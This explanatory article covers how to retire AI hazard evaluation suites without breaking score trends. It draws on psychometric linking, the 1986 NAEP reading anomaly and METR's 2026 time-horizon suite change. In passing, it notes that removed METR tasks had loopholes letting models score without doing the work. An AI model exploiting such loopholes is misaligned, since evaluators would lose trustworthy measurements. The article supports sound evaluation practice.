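# Retiring hazard evaluations of AI models without losing the trend

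## What is lost when a hazard test is replaced

A hazard evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something that could cause serious harm. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators run such tests on new models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, lists the capabilities that concern them: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, as well as psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and unconstrained autonomy. Most evaluations are suites, fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, which evaluators run together and report as one result, often the share of tasks the model solved.

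A single result is hard to interpret. Nobody has established how much real damage a score of 60% on a set of hacking exercises corresponds to, and the Singapore agenda lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk as an unsolved problem. Evaluators therefore read the results as a series. If successive models scored 20%, 40% and 60% over eighteen months, evaluators can tell that the ability is growing fast without knowing what 60% means by itself.

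Regulation now relies on such series too. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, developers who have sorted a risk into tiers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must also give their assumptions and uncertainties. One obvious way to estimate this date is to fit a line to test scores over time and extend it to a threshold. Replacing a test suite changes the measuring instrument, and Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record behind forecasts of this kind and argued that the date is meaningful only if the observations are comparable and the stated uncertainty includes such changes.

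### Why evaluators retire a suite

Retiring a suite means deciding to stop using it to judge new models. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven grounds for doing so. Of these, saturation, contamination and faulty items bear most directly on a trend.

A test suite is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as saturated if the gap between the best and fifth-best models is no larger than chance would produce and the scores are close to the ceiling. If the scores bunch together well below the ceiling, the paper calls the test stagnated, since better models may yet spread out again. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined showed saturation, older ones more often. A saturated hazard suite still shows that a model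 can do the tasks in it, but evaluators can no longer tell how much more the model could do.

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, raises scores with no matching rise in ability. Faulty items, such as questions with wrong answer keys or tasks that nobody could complete as written, tend to hold scores down near the top of the scale. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 90% and progress seems to stall. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a check of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which found errors in 6.49% of questions overall and in 57% of the questions examined in virology, a subject that a biological hazard test would draw on.

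The damage to older scores depends on why the test was replaced. Saturation leaves the early scores sound. Contamination makes the scores of models trained after the leak unreliable. A wrong answer key affects every model's score, but evaluators who kept the models' answers can rescore them.

After a test is retired, its series of scores usually stops. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models were released without reported scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The study notes that a missing score does not prove saturation, because a developer may also drop a test over cost or positioning.

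Scores from the new suite cannot simply continue the old suite's trend line. Suppose the last model on the old suite scored 90% and the next model scores 75% on a harder replacement. A plot of the two scores would show a fall, although the second model may be much stronger. Equal scores would not be comparable either, because, as *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains, identical scores from different sets of items represent different levels of ability. The same problem arose long ago in school testing. PISA, the OECD's international survey of fifteen-year-olds, gives different students different but overlapping sets of questions, so the OECD's *PISA 2015 Technical Report* (2017) rules out any comparison based on the number of correct answers.

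Continuing the series requires converting scores on one suite to the scale of the other, which testing specialists call linking. The conversion adds uncertainty to any comparison across the change, and this uncertainty is called the linking error.

### Four practices that preserve a trend

In an overlap run, evaluators test the same models on the old and new suites. Each model's ability is the same in both runs, so a difference between its two scores reflects the suites. Evaluators can use these differences to convert scores from one suite to the other, at least over the range of ability that the overlap models cover. The conversion assumes that both suites measure the same ability and that it will hold for later, stronger models. It also assumes equal conditions, because a model with better tools or a larger computing budget on the new suite will make that suite look easier than it is. Language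 models suit this design better than people do. They don't tire or improve with practice, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes, so one model can take any number of tests.

Anchor items are tasks kept unchanged from the old suite in the new one. Evaluators compare how earlier and later models did on these shared tasks to determine how hard the new tasks are relative to the old, even if the two suites were run on completely different models. This works only if the shared tasks are as hard as they were. Leaked answers, for example, can cause item drift, a change in an item's difficulty for reasons other than the ability being measured. To limit the effect of drift, *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) fits a provisional link, discards the tenth of the anchors that lie farthest from it, and refits, up to five times. That works against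 a few drifting items, but if most of the anchors have drifted in the same direction, the fit will shift with them.

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, tested the method on results from more than 400 language models, adding datasets one at a time and holding the estimated properties of earlier anchors fixed. With 100 anchor questions per dataset, they predicted full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points. Anchors spread over the whole range of difficulty did much better than anchors chosen only for how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. But the method needed dozens of reference models, and about a hundred on one collection, so a hazard suite that has been run on only a dozen models would have far too few.

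Linking through common models and linking through common items fail in different ways. When the link relies on common models, the models are the sample, so precision depends on how many of them took both suites, and evaluators need access to them when the suite changes. With common items, the sample is the tasks, and evaluators don't need the old models, but the old tasks must have stayed secure. If the suites share no tasks, evaluators can only link them through common models, and school testing offers some reassurance that this is enough. In *Common-person equating with the Rasch model*, Masters (1985) linked 14 forms of a reading test that had no items in common, first using item difficulty and then using reader ability, and obtained practically equivalent results. Masters also noted that the reader-based method helps check whether the forms measure a single ability. This check is important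 for hazard suites because a new suite is rarely just a harder version of the old one.

A private held-out set consists of items that are never published, so that models cannot have trained on them. It does not link one suite to another, but it helps to detect contamination. If a model does far better on public items than on private ones of the same difficulty, exposure to the public items is the likely cause. This comparison assumes that the two groups of items were equally hard to begin with and that the private ones stayed private. Secrecy should not be expected to delay saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets made little difference to it, and the EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group they belong to, lists the protective effect of such sets among the myths of the field. The evidence is thin, since only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, but the result is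 what one would expect, because hiding the answers does not stop models from getting better at the tasks.

The fourth practice is to publish legacy scores, meaning results from a retired suite that stay available with their version and test conditions. Legacy scores don't convert old results to the new suite's scale, but without them there is no earlier trend to connect to the new results. The conditions matter as much as the score, because anyone who uses a legacy score without them has to assume that they matched those of the newer runs. Costa describes each score as the product of a model, a test, its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date.

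### The arithmetic of a link

Percentages are a poor scale for linking because they squeeze together near 0 and 100. The usual remedy is to convert each score p, written as a fraction, to log-odds:

L(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6.

On the log-odds scale, a model's scores on the old and new suites should have a simple relation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which links dozens of tests at once, assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D. In log-odds, the curve becomes a straight line, L = s × (C − D), where the slope s shows how quickly scores rise with capability. If both suites have the same s, subtracting a model's old log-odds from its new log-odds cancels C and leaves s × (D of the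 old suite − D of the new suite). Every model should then show the same difference, apart from noise.

The simplest link follows directly. Run k models on both suites and, for each, compute the difference d = L(new) − L(old). Then:

shift = average of the k differences

standard error of the shift = (standard deviation of the differences) / √k

To place a later model on the old scale, subtract the shift from its new log-odds.

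An invented example shows the steps. Three models take both suites.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | L(old) | L(new) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 0.85 | −1.39 | −2.23 |
| B | 80% | 35% | 1.39 | −0.62 | −2.01 |
| C | 90% | 55% | 2.20 | 0.20 | −2.00 |

The three models' scores drop by 50, 45 and 35 percentage points, so no single correction in percentage points would fit them all. In log-odds the drops are nearly equal, with an average of −2.08 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Dividing the standard deviation by √3 gives a standard error of about 0.08. A fourth model now scores 75% on the new suite, which is 1.10 in log-odds. Subtracting −2.08 gives 3.18, or about 96% on the old suite, so the apparent fall from 90% to 75% was actually a rise.

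The 0.08 slightly understates the uncertainty in the link, because it is based on a standard deviation estimated from three numbers. The usual statistical correction for this widens the 95% interval to about 0.33 either side of the shift, which corresponds to old-suite scores between 94.5% and 97%.

One overlap model is enough to calculate a shift, because a single shared point fixes the offset between two scales. *linking and equating* (2014) compares this to aligning two thermometers from one common reading. If only model A had been available, the shift would have been −2.23, but a single difference has no standard deviation, so the data would not have shown whether the error was 0.1 or 1. *The Computation of Equating Errors in International Surveys in Education* (Monseur and Berezner, 2007) likewise notes that the uncertainty of a link resting on a single item is probably large and cannot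 be estimated.

The same paper also applies the formula to anchor items, with shared items in place of shared models. In 2003, PISA reused 28 of its 138 reading items from 2000. The statisticians calculated how much each item's estimated difficulty had changed between the two years. The variance of these changes was 0.0475, and dividing it by 28 and taking the square root gave a linking error of 0.041, or 3.75 points on the PISA scale. This figure was too small because the 28 items came in 8 groups, each built around one text, and items in a group tended to shift together. Allowing for this raised the error to 0.062. The same mistake is easy to make with overlap models, since five versions of one developer's model may share strengths and weaknesses and so provide less information than five unrelated models.

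### When the suites differ in slope

A plain shift fails if scores rise faster with capability on one suite than on the other. The relation then needs two constants:

L(new) = a + b × L(old)

In terms of the S-shaped curves, b is the new suite's slope divided by the old one's, and b = 1 brings back the plain shift. Burga León, in *Common-Item (or Common Person) Equating with Different Test Discriminations*, gives a version that needs only means and standard deviations, and it works for common items or common test-takers. Applied to overlap models, it reads:

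L(old) = mean old + (L(new) − mean new) × (SD old / SD new)

Here each mean and standard deviation (SD) refers to the overlap models' log-odds on that suite. In the invented example, the new scores are more spread out than the old by a factor of 1.17, and the fourth model's 75% converts to log-odds of 2.93, or about 95%. The results of the two methods differ by one percentage point, or 0.24 in log-odds, which is about three times the standard error of the shift. That standard error reflects how much the shift varies across the overlap models, but not the chance that a shift is the wrong form of link. That risk is greatest outside the range of the overlap models. The fourth model is outside that range, since none of the three overlap models scored above 55% on the new suite.

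Fitting a slope also has a drawback, because three points are too few to estimate it precisely. In the example, a regression gives a 95% interval for b from about −0.3 to 2.6. Costa examined two real links, one with six shared systems and one with seven, and calculated that a departure from b = 1 had to be near 25% for either link to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10% departure with the same noise and spread of scores would take roughly 23 to 31 systems. Choosing systems that span the old suite's whole range can lower that number, so choosing the overlap models deserves as much care as deciding how many to use.

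The choice of scale also affects whether a constant shift is enough to convert old scores to new ones. For six systems tested on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 0.98 in log-odds, which suggests that a shift is enough, and 1.31 in percentages, which suggests that it is not. MMLU-Pro changed the content of the questions, so even the log-odds result does not establish that the two exams measure the same thing. Costa's regressions also treat the old scores as free of error, but those scores contain noise, which tends to flatten the fitted slope.

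### From linking error to a forecast date

Suppose ability grows by 1 log-odds unit every six months, and a developer wants to forecast when its models will reach some threshold on the old scale. A linking error shifts the forecast date by the size of the error divided by the growth rate, so an error of 0.5 log-odds units shifts it by three months. The forecast date will be three months too early if the conversion makes the new models look too strong, and if it makes them look too weak, they will reach the threshold three months before the forecast date.

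This assumes that the growth rate is known. If analysts estimate the rate from points on both sides of the change, an error in the link affects both the rate and the remaining distance to the threshold. Suppose one model takes the old suite and another takes the new one a year later. True growth is 2 units and the threshold is another 2 units ahead, so the correct forecast is twelve months. If the link overstates the second model's score by 0.5, growth appears to be 2.5 units a year, with only 1.5 units to go. The forecast becomes 7.2 months, almost five months too early. Restating the threshold on the new suite does not avoid the problem, because analysts still need the link to convert the older scores before using them to estimate the rate. They could discard the older scores, but would then have no measured trend until several new models had taken the new suite.

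More testing on the new suite does not help either. A wrong link moves every converted score in the same direction, so averaging over many models leaves it intact. In the OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) the link error accordingly enters the uncertainty of a change as a term of its own:

standard error of a change = √( error of new score² + error of old score² + linking error² )

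The OECD estimates the link error by comparing the average scores of countries that took part in both rounds, before and after it rescales the older results. In a hazard series, models tested on both the old and new evaluations would serve the same purpose. The link error for PISA reading between 2015 and 2018 was 3.93 points, so a change of less than about 8 points in a country's average could not have been statistically significant, however many students the country tested.

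Leaving the term out can produce false trends. Monseur and Berezner give the example of Cyprus in TIMSS, an international mathematics and science survey whose published errors did not include the link. Its mathematics score rose by 9 points between 1995 and 1999, then fell by 17 points by 2003, and both changes were statistically significant. Pupils may really have improved and then slipped back, but Monseur and Berezner could not rule out that the choice of shared items had produced the pattern. A false jump in a hazard series could trigger costly safeguards too soon, and a false dip could delay them.

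### Why the overlap run cannot wait

Log-odds become unstable as scores approach 100%. If a model's results on n tasks are independent, the standard error of its log-odds is about 1 / √( n × p × (1 − p) ), where p is its score. On a suite of 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.22 for a score of 70%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.71 at 98%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite and no link is possible. Solving one more task, to go from 98 to 99, raises a model's log-odds by 0.7, which equals about four months of progress at the growth rate above. Evaluators who wait until the old suite has saturated will have to base the link on its least informative scores.

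The new suite limits how weak an overlap model can be. If it is harder by 5 log-odds units, a model that scores 90% on the old suite will score about 6% on the new one, and weaker models will score close to zero. Ho and colleagues thought their method had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests in their collection, because few models did well on them and most scores lay on the flat part of the curve. An overlap model is informative only if it scores in the middle range on both suites. If the step between suites is too large, no model will do so, but a suite of intermediate difficulty could bridge the gap.

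Evaluators can also lose access to old models. San Joaquin and colleagues observe that replacing a benchmark should be quick and cheap because evaluators can immediately run the new one on the models that took the old one. That holds only while those models remain available. Outside evaluators usually reach a closed model through its developer's service, and they cannot run the new benchmark on the model once the developer withdraws it. Models with downloadable weights do not have this problem, and Costa recommends keeping a standing panel of them to test repeatedly. But if they are less capable than the strongest closed models, the panel cannot link the old and new benchmarks at the top of the scale, where the link is most needed for a threshold forecast.

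Leaked answers also shorten the time available for running both suites on the same models. If those models have already been exposed to answers from the old suite, their old scores are too high. The new suite then looks harder than it is, and converting later models' scores to the old scale makes every one of those models look too strong. An evaluator who kept some of the old items private can compute the conversion from those items alone.

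## The US school reading survey of 1986

Much of what testing specialists know about keeping a trend through a change of test comes from a failed changeover in 1986 at the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey mandated by Congress that tests national samples of American pupils. In the 1980s it covered ages 9, 13 and 17, and its reading trend went back to 1971. The staff reused reading questions from 1984 in the 1986 round, but the trend still broke because they had changed the booklets in which the questions appeared.

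Educational Testing Service, which had run NAEP since 1983, sorted the questions into timed blocks and combined the blocks into many different booklets, so pupils in the same room answered different questions. To put everyone on a single scale from 0 to 500, its statisticians used item response theory, a family of models that estimate ability from which questions a person answers correctly and how hard those questions are. The models assume that a question is equally hard wherever it appears. The questions kept from 1984 served as anchor items, so any comparison with 1984 depended on their difficulty staying the same.

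Mazzeo and von Davier's *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design* describes what the staff changed around those questions. The staff regrouped the passages, so a question could appear beside different questions and at a different place in its block. They paired reading with mathematics, science and, for the oldest pupils, subjects such as history, whereas the 1984 booklets had paired it with writing. Each block had more questions and ran one to two minutes longer. The ink colour and the length of the printed lines also changed, and pupils filled in an oval instead of circling their answer.

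### The reported fall and the search for a cause

*Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) recounts that average reading scores in 1986 fell too sharply among 17-year-olds to be credible, fell less among 9-year-olds and rose slightly among 13-year-olds. NAEP had seen nothing close to the two falls since its reading trend began. In *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988), NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, said that if the falls were real, the whole world would have noticed a reading problem. Test publishers and state officials had seen no similar decline, and the scores of 13-year-olds and the scores in other subjects looked normal. The staff held back a trend report due in September 1987 and began looking for an error.

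In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. The staff also considered the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, but found no explanation there. That left the changes to the assessment itself, whose effect Beaton and colleagues could not estimate from the existing data. Nobody had given the old and new booklets to comparable groups of pupils in 1986, so the results could have come from weaker pupils or harder booklets.

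The US Education Department meanwhile appointed a panel of 15 experts, chaired by Haertel. According to *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988), the panel noticed that the average had fallen and that the gap between weak and strong readers had widened. Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had answered more questions about their background, and the panel suspected that such changes had hurt weaker readers most. It also thought the 1984 average for 17-year-olds might have been too high, because stricter graduation rules may have pushed weak pupils out of school before the survey reached them.

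One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the falls were real and that schools had caused them, for example by teaching less phonics in the early grades. Haertel answered that curricula do not change fast enough to explain so large a drop in two years. This was a reasonable ground for doubting Chall's explanation, but it could not establish how much of the fall came from the booklets.

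### The 1988 experiment

To find out, NAEP drew two random samples of pupils at each age in 1988. One sample took the test with the 1984 booklets and procedures, the other with those of 1986. Random selection makes two large groups about equally able, so a difference between their averages estimates the effect of the booklets and procedures. The staff could then separate that effect from a change in ability:

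reported change, 1984 to 1986 = real change + booklet effect

booklet effect = 1988 average with 1986 booklets − 1988 average with 1984 booklets

The calculation assumes that the new booklets had the same effect on pupils in 1986 as in 1988. That was a fairly safe assumption, because the rounds were only two years apart and tested pupils of the same ages.

Mazzeo and von Davier give the size of the effect in points and in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. The points for age 13 in the table were converted from standard deviations.

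| Age | Reported change, 1984–86 | Size of booklet effect, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Fall | 0.05 standard deviations, about 2 points |
| 13 | Slight rise | 0.16 standard deviations, about 6 points |
| 17 | Sharp fall | 0.22 standard deviations, about 8 points |

At ages 13 and 17, changes in the test's layout, order and timing had larger effects than any change in reading that NAEP had reported between 1971 and 1984.

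The final report was *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, by Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990). According to Rothman's summary in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), reading ability had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. At age 17, then, the booklets explained most of the fall, which must have been somewhat more than 8 points. Chall had been right that some of the decline was real, but it was only a small part. At age 9 the booklets accounted for only about 2 points, and the investigators admitted that they did not fully understand the results.

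The figures for 13-year-olds are the most troubling. NAEP first reported a slight rise at that age, but the final report showed a slight decline, which suggests that the 1986 booklets made the test easier for 13-year-olds and harder for 17-year-olds. The staff had taken the normal-looking score at 13 as a sign that the scores at 9 and 17 were wrong, but the booklets had distorted it about three times as much as the score at 9. NAEP would probably have published the distorted score if the results at the other ages had not been alarming.

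The experiment tested all the changes together, so it could not show how much each had contributed. Haertel attributes much of the problem to questions that had moved within the booklets and to the influence of neighbouring questions, but adds that the full explanation may never be known. A question tends to be harder near the end of a booklet than near the beginning because pupils tire, lose interest or run out of time.

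NAEP left the 1986 averages out of the series rather than correcting them. The 1988 averages came from the old booklets and were almost identical to those for 1984. At age 13 the average was 257 in both years, and at age 17 it rose from 289 to 290. Education Week (1990) could therefore report steady scores for 13-year-olds and a small improvement for 17-year-olds, with no sign of a collapse in between. The investigators advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure". They also recommended that NAEP use a new question to measure long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive rounds.

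### Anchor items that drift without leaking

The anchor items in 1986 had kept the same wording and had not been leaked, but they drifted because their surroundings changed. The linking error does not reveal this drift, because it reflects only how much the changes in difficulty differ from one anchor item to another. If new booklets make every item harder by the same small amount, the linking error does not increase, even though the results show a decline in reading ability that never happened.

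PISA has had similar trouble. It assigns test booklets at random, so average scores should be about the same for each booklet. Mazzeo and von Davier report that the averages differed by far more than chance would explain in virtually all countries, in each of the first three rounds. The reading questions that linked those rounds also changed position in the booklets. In 2000 they always came first or after other reading questions, but in 2003 some pupils reached them only after a long stretch of mathematics. PISA's statisticians corrected for the booklet effects with one set of adjustments for all countries, although the effects varied by country. It is unknown how much this affected the published trends.

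In Florida, third-grade reading results appeared to rise and then drop around 2006. Buros, a testing centre that reviewed the state's exam, judged that the most likely cause was the anchor items and how the state had used them.

NAEP has since protected its anchors by repeating whole blocks, with the same questions in the same order. Its 2005 and 2007 reading tests for eighth-graders had 13 blocks each and shared 10 of them. NAEP's staff assume that any change to a question's context matters until they have evidence that it does not.

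### Keeping the old test as a separate series

Since its 1984 redesign, NAEP had collected some data by the old methods alongside the new. After the anomaly, it also separated the two into distinct programmes, as Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*. The main assessment could change with teaching and testing, while a smaller long-term trend assessment kept the same booklets and procedures. The main assessment adopted new content and scales from 1990, and the two programmes have reported reading on separate scales since 1992.

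In the old series, NAEP gave 13-year-olds the same 107 questions on 43 reading passages from 1984 to 1999, and their average never moved by more than 3 points between rounds. But the same question can change in difficulty over time. Kolen cites a science question about acid rain that became easier over the years, presumably because the news had made the subject familiar. NAEP dropped science from the series after 1999 because much of the science content was out of date. A fixed test can also miss progress. As *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) points out, pupils may improve at things that schools began teaching after its questions were written.

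Running two programmes also costs money. NAEP planned a long-term round for 2016 but postponed it to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly for budget reasons. NCES's *Treatment of Items in the Scaling of the 2020 Reading Long-Term Trend* records that the 2020 round did not include 17-year-olds. The series has survived partly because federal law requires it. K-12 Dive (2026) reported new results for 9- and 13-year-olds tested in 2025.

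Running a separate series does not link it to the new test. Haertel notes that the trends from the two NAEP programmes do not quite match in the years both cover. The programmes differ in content, question format and whether they sample pupils by age or by school grade, and it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. Kolen considered merging the two and concluded that this would take extensive research with no assurance of success. One of the two options he favoured was to keep the old series and replace some of its questions from time to time, using random groups or shared questions to link the versions.

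### Bridge studies

NAEP changed the old series in 2004, and this time it measured the effect before relying on the new version. It ran a bridge study, giving the test under the old and new procedures at the same time to comparable groups. The new version allowed extra help for pupils with disabilities and those still learning English. It dropped the science questions, the answer option "I don't know", and the tape recordings that had set the pace. According to NCES's *NAEP 2004 Trends in Academic Progress*, about 14,000 pupils per subject took the old version, while 24,000 took the new one in reading and 22,000 in mathematics.

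The results differed by only a few points, and NAEP reported both on the existing scale. It has used the new version ever since. In the same round, the staff tried out replacement questions for the first time in two decades, so they could later publish some of the old ones without ending the series.

A bridge study needs thousands of pupils because each pupil takes only one version. If the three ages had equal shares of the 2004 reading samples, about 4,700 pupils of each age took the old version and 8,000 the new. The standard error of the difference between two such random groups is

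standard deviation × √(1/4,700 + 1/8,000) = 0.018 standard deviations

or about 0.7 points. The true figure is higher, because NAEP samples whole schools and pupils at one school tend to resemble each other. Even a study of this size could therefore miss an effect of a point or so.

If a bridge study finds that a change has a negligible effect, the old trend continues. Otherwise, statisticians can subtract the effect from later results. That correction is an average, and Mazzeo and von Davier warn that it will be wrong for any group that responds differently to the change. Measuring the effect separately for every country in PISA, for example, would often be too expensive.

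### How far the analogy with AI models holds

AI evaluators have a large advantage over NAEP because they can give both suites to the same model. In the earlier invented example, three models took both suites, and the standard error of the link was about 0.08 log-odds units. If three models had taken the old suite and three others, with the same average ability and spread, had taken the new one, differences in ability between models would no longer cancel, and the standard error would rise to about 0.6. Comparing random groups works with thousands of pupils, but it would be too imprecise to be useful with a handful of models.

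Evaluators can also separate effects that NAEP had to measure together. The order of tasks usually does not affect a model, because each task starts in a fresh session. But the prompt, the tools, the computing budget, the required answer format and the software that runs the task can all affect a model's score, much as the booklet around a question can affect a student's answer. A change of software altered some scores when METR, an independent evaluator, replaced its suite in January 2026. An evaluator can measure the effect of the conditions alone by running a model on the old tasks under both old and new conditions. Running the same model on the new tasks under the new conditions then shows how much harder the new tasks are than the old ones.

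It is less clear that the result will apply to other models. NAEP drew its samples at random from the pupils it wanted to describe, so an effect measured on a large sample of 17-year-olds held for 17-year-olds in general. Evaluators can use only the overlap models they can obtain, but the link has to work for future models that may be much stronger. The 1988 results show that a correction based on one group can fail for another. A correction based on 9-year-olds would have removed only about a quarter of the distortion at age 17, and would probably have increased it at age 13.

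Pupils have little chance to prepare for NAEP's questions, because the programme keeps its trend questions secret, drops each one from the series when it is published, and tests different pupils in every round. Even so, Stedman (2009), in *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment*, cites evidence that scores in the 1970s were higher on questions NAEP had released. Stedman also warns that as the survey attracts more attention, teachers will prepare pupils for it more and it will measure trends less well. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) found that results on the states' own tests rose faster than their NAEP results, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Teaching to the state tests is one possible reason, though differences in content could also contribute. The risk from exposure is greater with AI, because once a task has leaked, developers may train every later model on it, knowingly or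 not.

The speed of AI progress makes an old test less useful as a permanent second series. NAEP could use the same booklets for 15 years because pupils' average ability hardly changed, but AI models can become too capable for a hazard suite much sooner. Rapid progress also makes errors harder to notice. An 8-point error stood out in NAEP because real changes were small, but in a series where scores normally rise by 20 points a year, the same error could look like a modest slowdown.

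NAEP missed the overlap between its old and new surveys but could still run one two years late, because a new group of 17-year-olds was available and read about as well as the 1984 group. An AI evaluator that waits two years may have no comparable models left to test.

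## METR's change of task suite in January 2026

METR publishes the time horizons of leading AI models, one of the most widely cited series of AI measurements. On 29 January 2026 it replaced the task suite used to measure them, Time Horizon 1.0, with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. Unlike NAEP in 1986, METR tested some models on both versions before relying on the new one and published the results, but the measured trend still changed.

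A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR uses it to track how much models can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, connects this ability to hazards such as AI systems developing weapons or copying themselves outside human control.

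By late 2025 the old suite had too few hard tasks. METR (2025) said in its November progress report that most of the tasks took people eight hours or less and that leading models could already complete many of them. A month later a LessWrong user, shash42, pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the year's progress at the frontier had been at horizons of one to four hours, where the suite had only 14 tasks.

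### How a time horizon is fitted

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. METR hired experienced professionals, timed their attempts at the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It used researchers' estimates for the 21 tasks that had no human times. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a pass or a fail.

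For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates. In log-odds the curve is a straight line:

L = β × ( ln h − ln t )

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, L is 0 and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 should solve 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

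The equation has the same form as the one Ho and colleagues use to link benchmarks, but uses the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. In principle, this removes the need for linking. If human time fully captured difficulty, a two-hour task in a new suite would be as hard as a two-hour task in the old one, and METR could swap tasks without changing any model's horizon.

In practice, tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for models. Kwa and colleagues expected this to shift all models' horizons in the same direction, since an easier set of tasks would raise every horizon. They were therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. They regressed the logarithm of h on the release dates of the leading models and found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. By January 2026, with newer models included,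 the doubling time on the old suite had fallen to 196 days.

The horizon estimate for a single model is imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest model METR had measured on the old suite. Its estimated horizon was 289 minutes, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. A week before the changeover, Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, warned in a note for METR (2026) that many readers overstated the precision of such figures.

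### The new suite

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. All the new tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks only after the original paper. Most of the removed and updated tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work.

| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
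| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed by people | 6 | 5 |
| Models measured | 33 | 14 |
| Software that runs the tasks | Vivaria | Inspect |

The two suites share 155 tasks, which could in principle serve as anchor items. But METR rewrote the definitions of 27, revised the human times of 13, and did both for another 13, leaving 102 unchanged. As many as 66 of those may be the tasks that take seconds, which are of little use for measuring a modern model, so as few as 36 longer tasks may have carried over unchanged.

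METR revised the human times for 26 tasks. Such a revision changes a model's horizon even if its passes and failures stay the same, which has no counterpart in a school test. If METR decides that a task takes people three hours instead of two, the task moves along the horizontal axis, and the model gets a different horizon.

Adding long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. However, people had timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and METR relied on estimates of length for the other 26. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of about four of the true length.

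### The models that took both suites

METR re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models using the new suite. Some of the other 19 were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the oldest in the series, would have needed large changes to the scaffold, the program that lets a model use tools. Others had been far behind the leading models when they were released, so they had little bearing on the trend. Time was also a constraint. Evaluating one model usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

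METR ran two OpenAI models, o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 (GPT-4 0314), on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew the models. It used its old software for these runs because it had not yet moved to the new software. Without the GPT-4 run, the new series would have lost its earliest point, from March 2023.

In its announcement, METR listed both estimates for seven models:

| Model | Old suite, minutes (95% interval) | New suite, minutes | Change |
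|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 | +11% |

METR noted that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. GPT-4 1106 is an exception, but falling within the intervals is too weak a test of agreement. The intervals allow for METR having drawn a completely different set of tasks, whereas the two suites share 155 tasks, so two estimates for one model should be much closer together than the width of the intervals implies.

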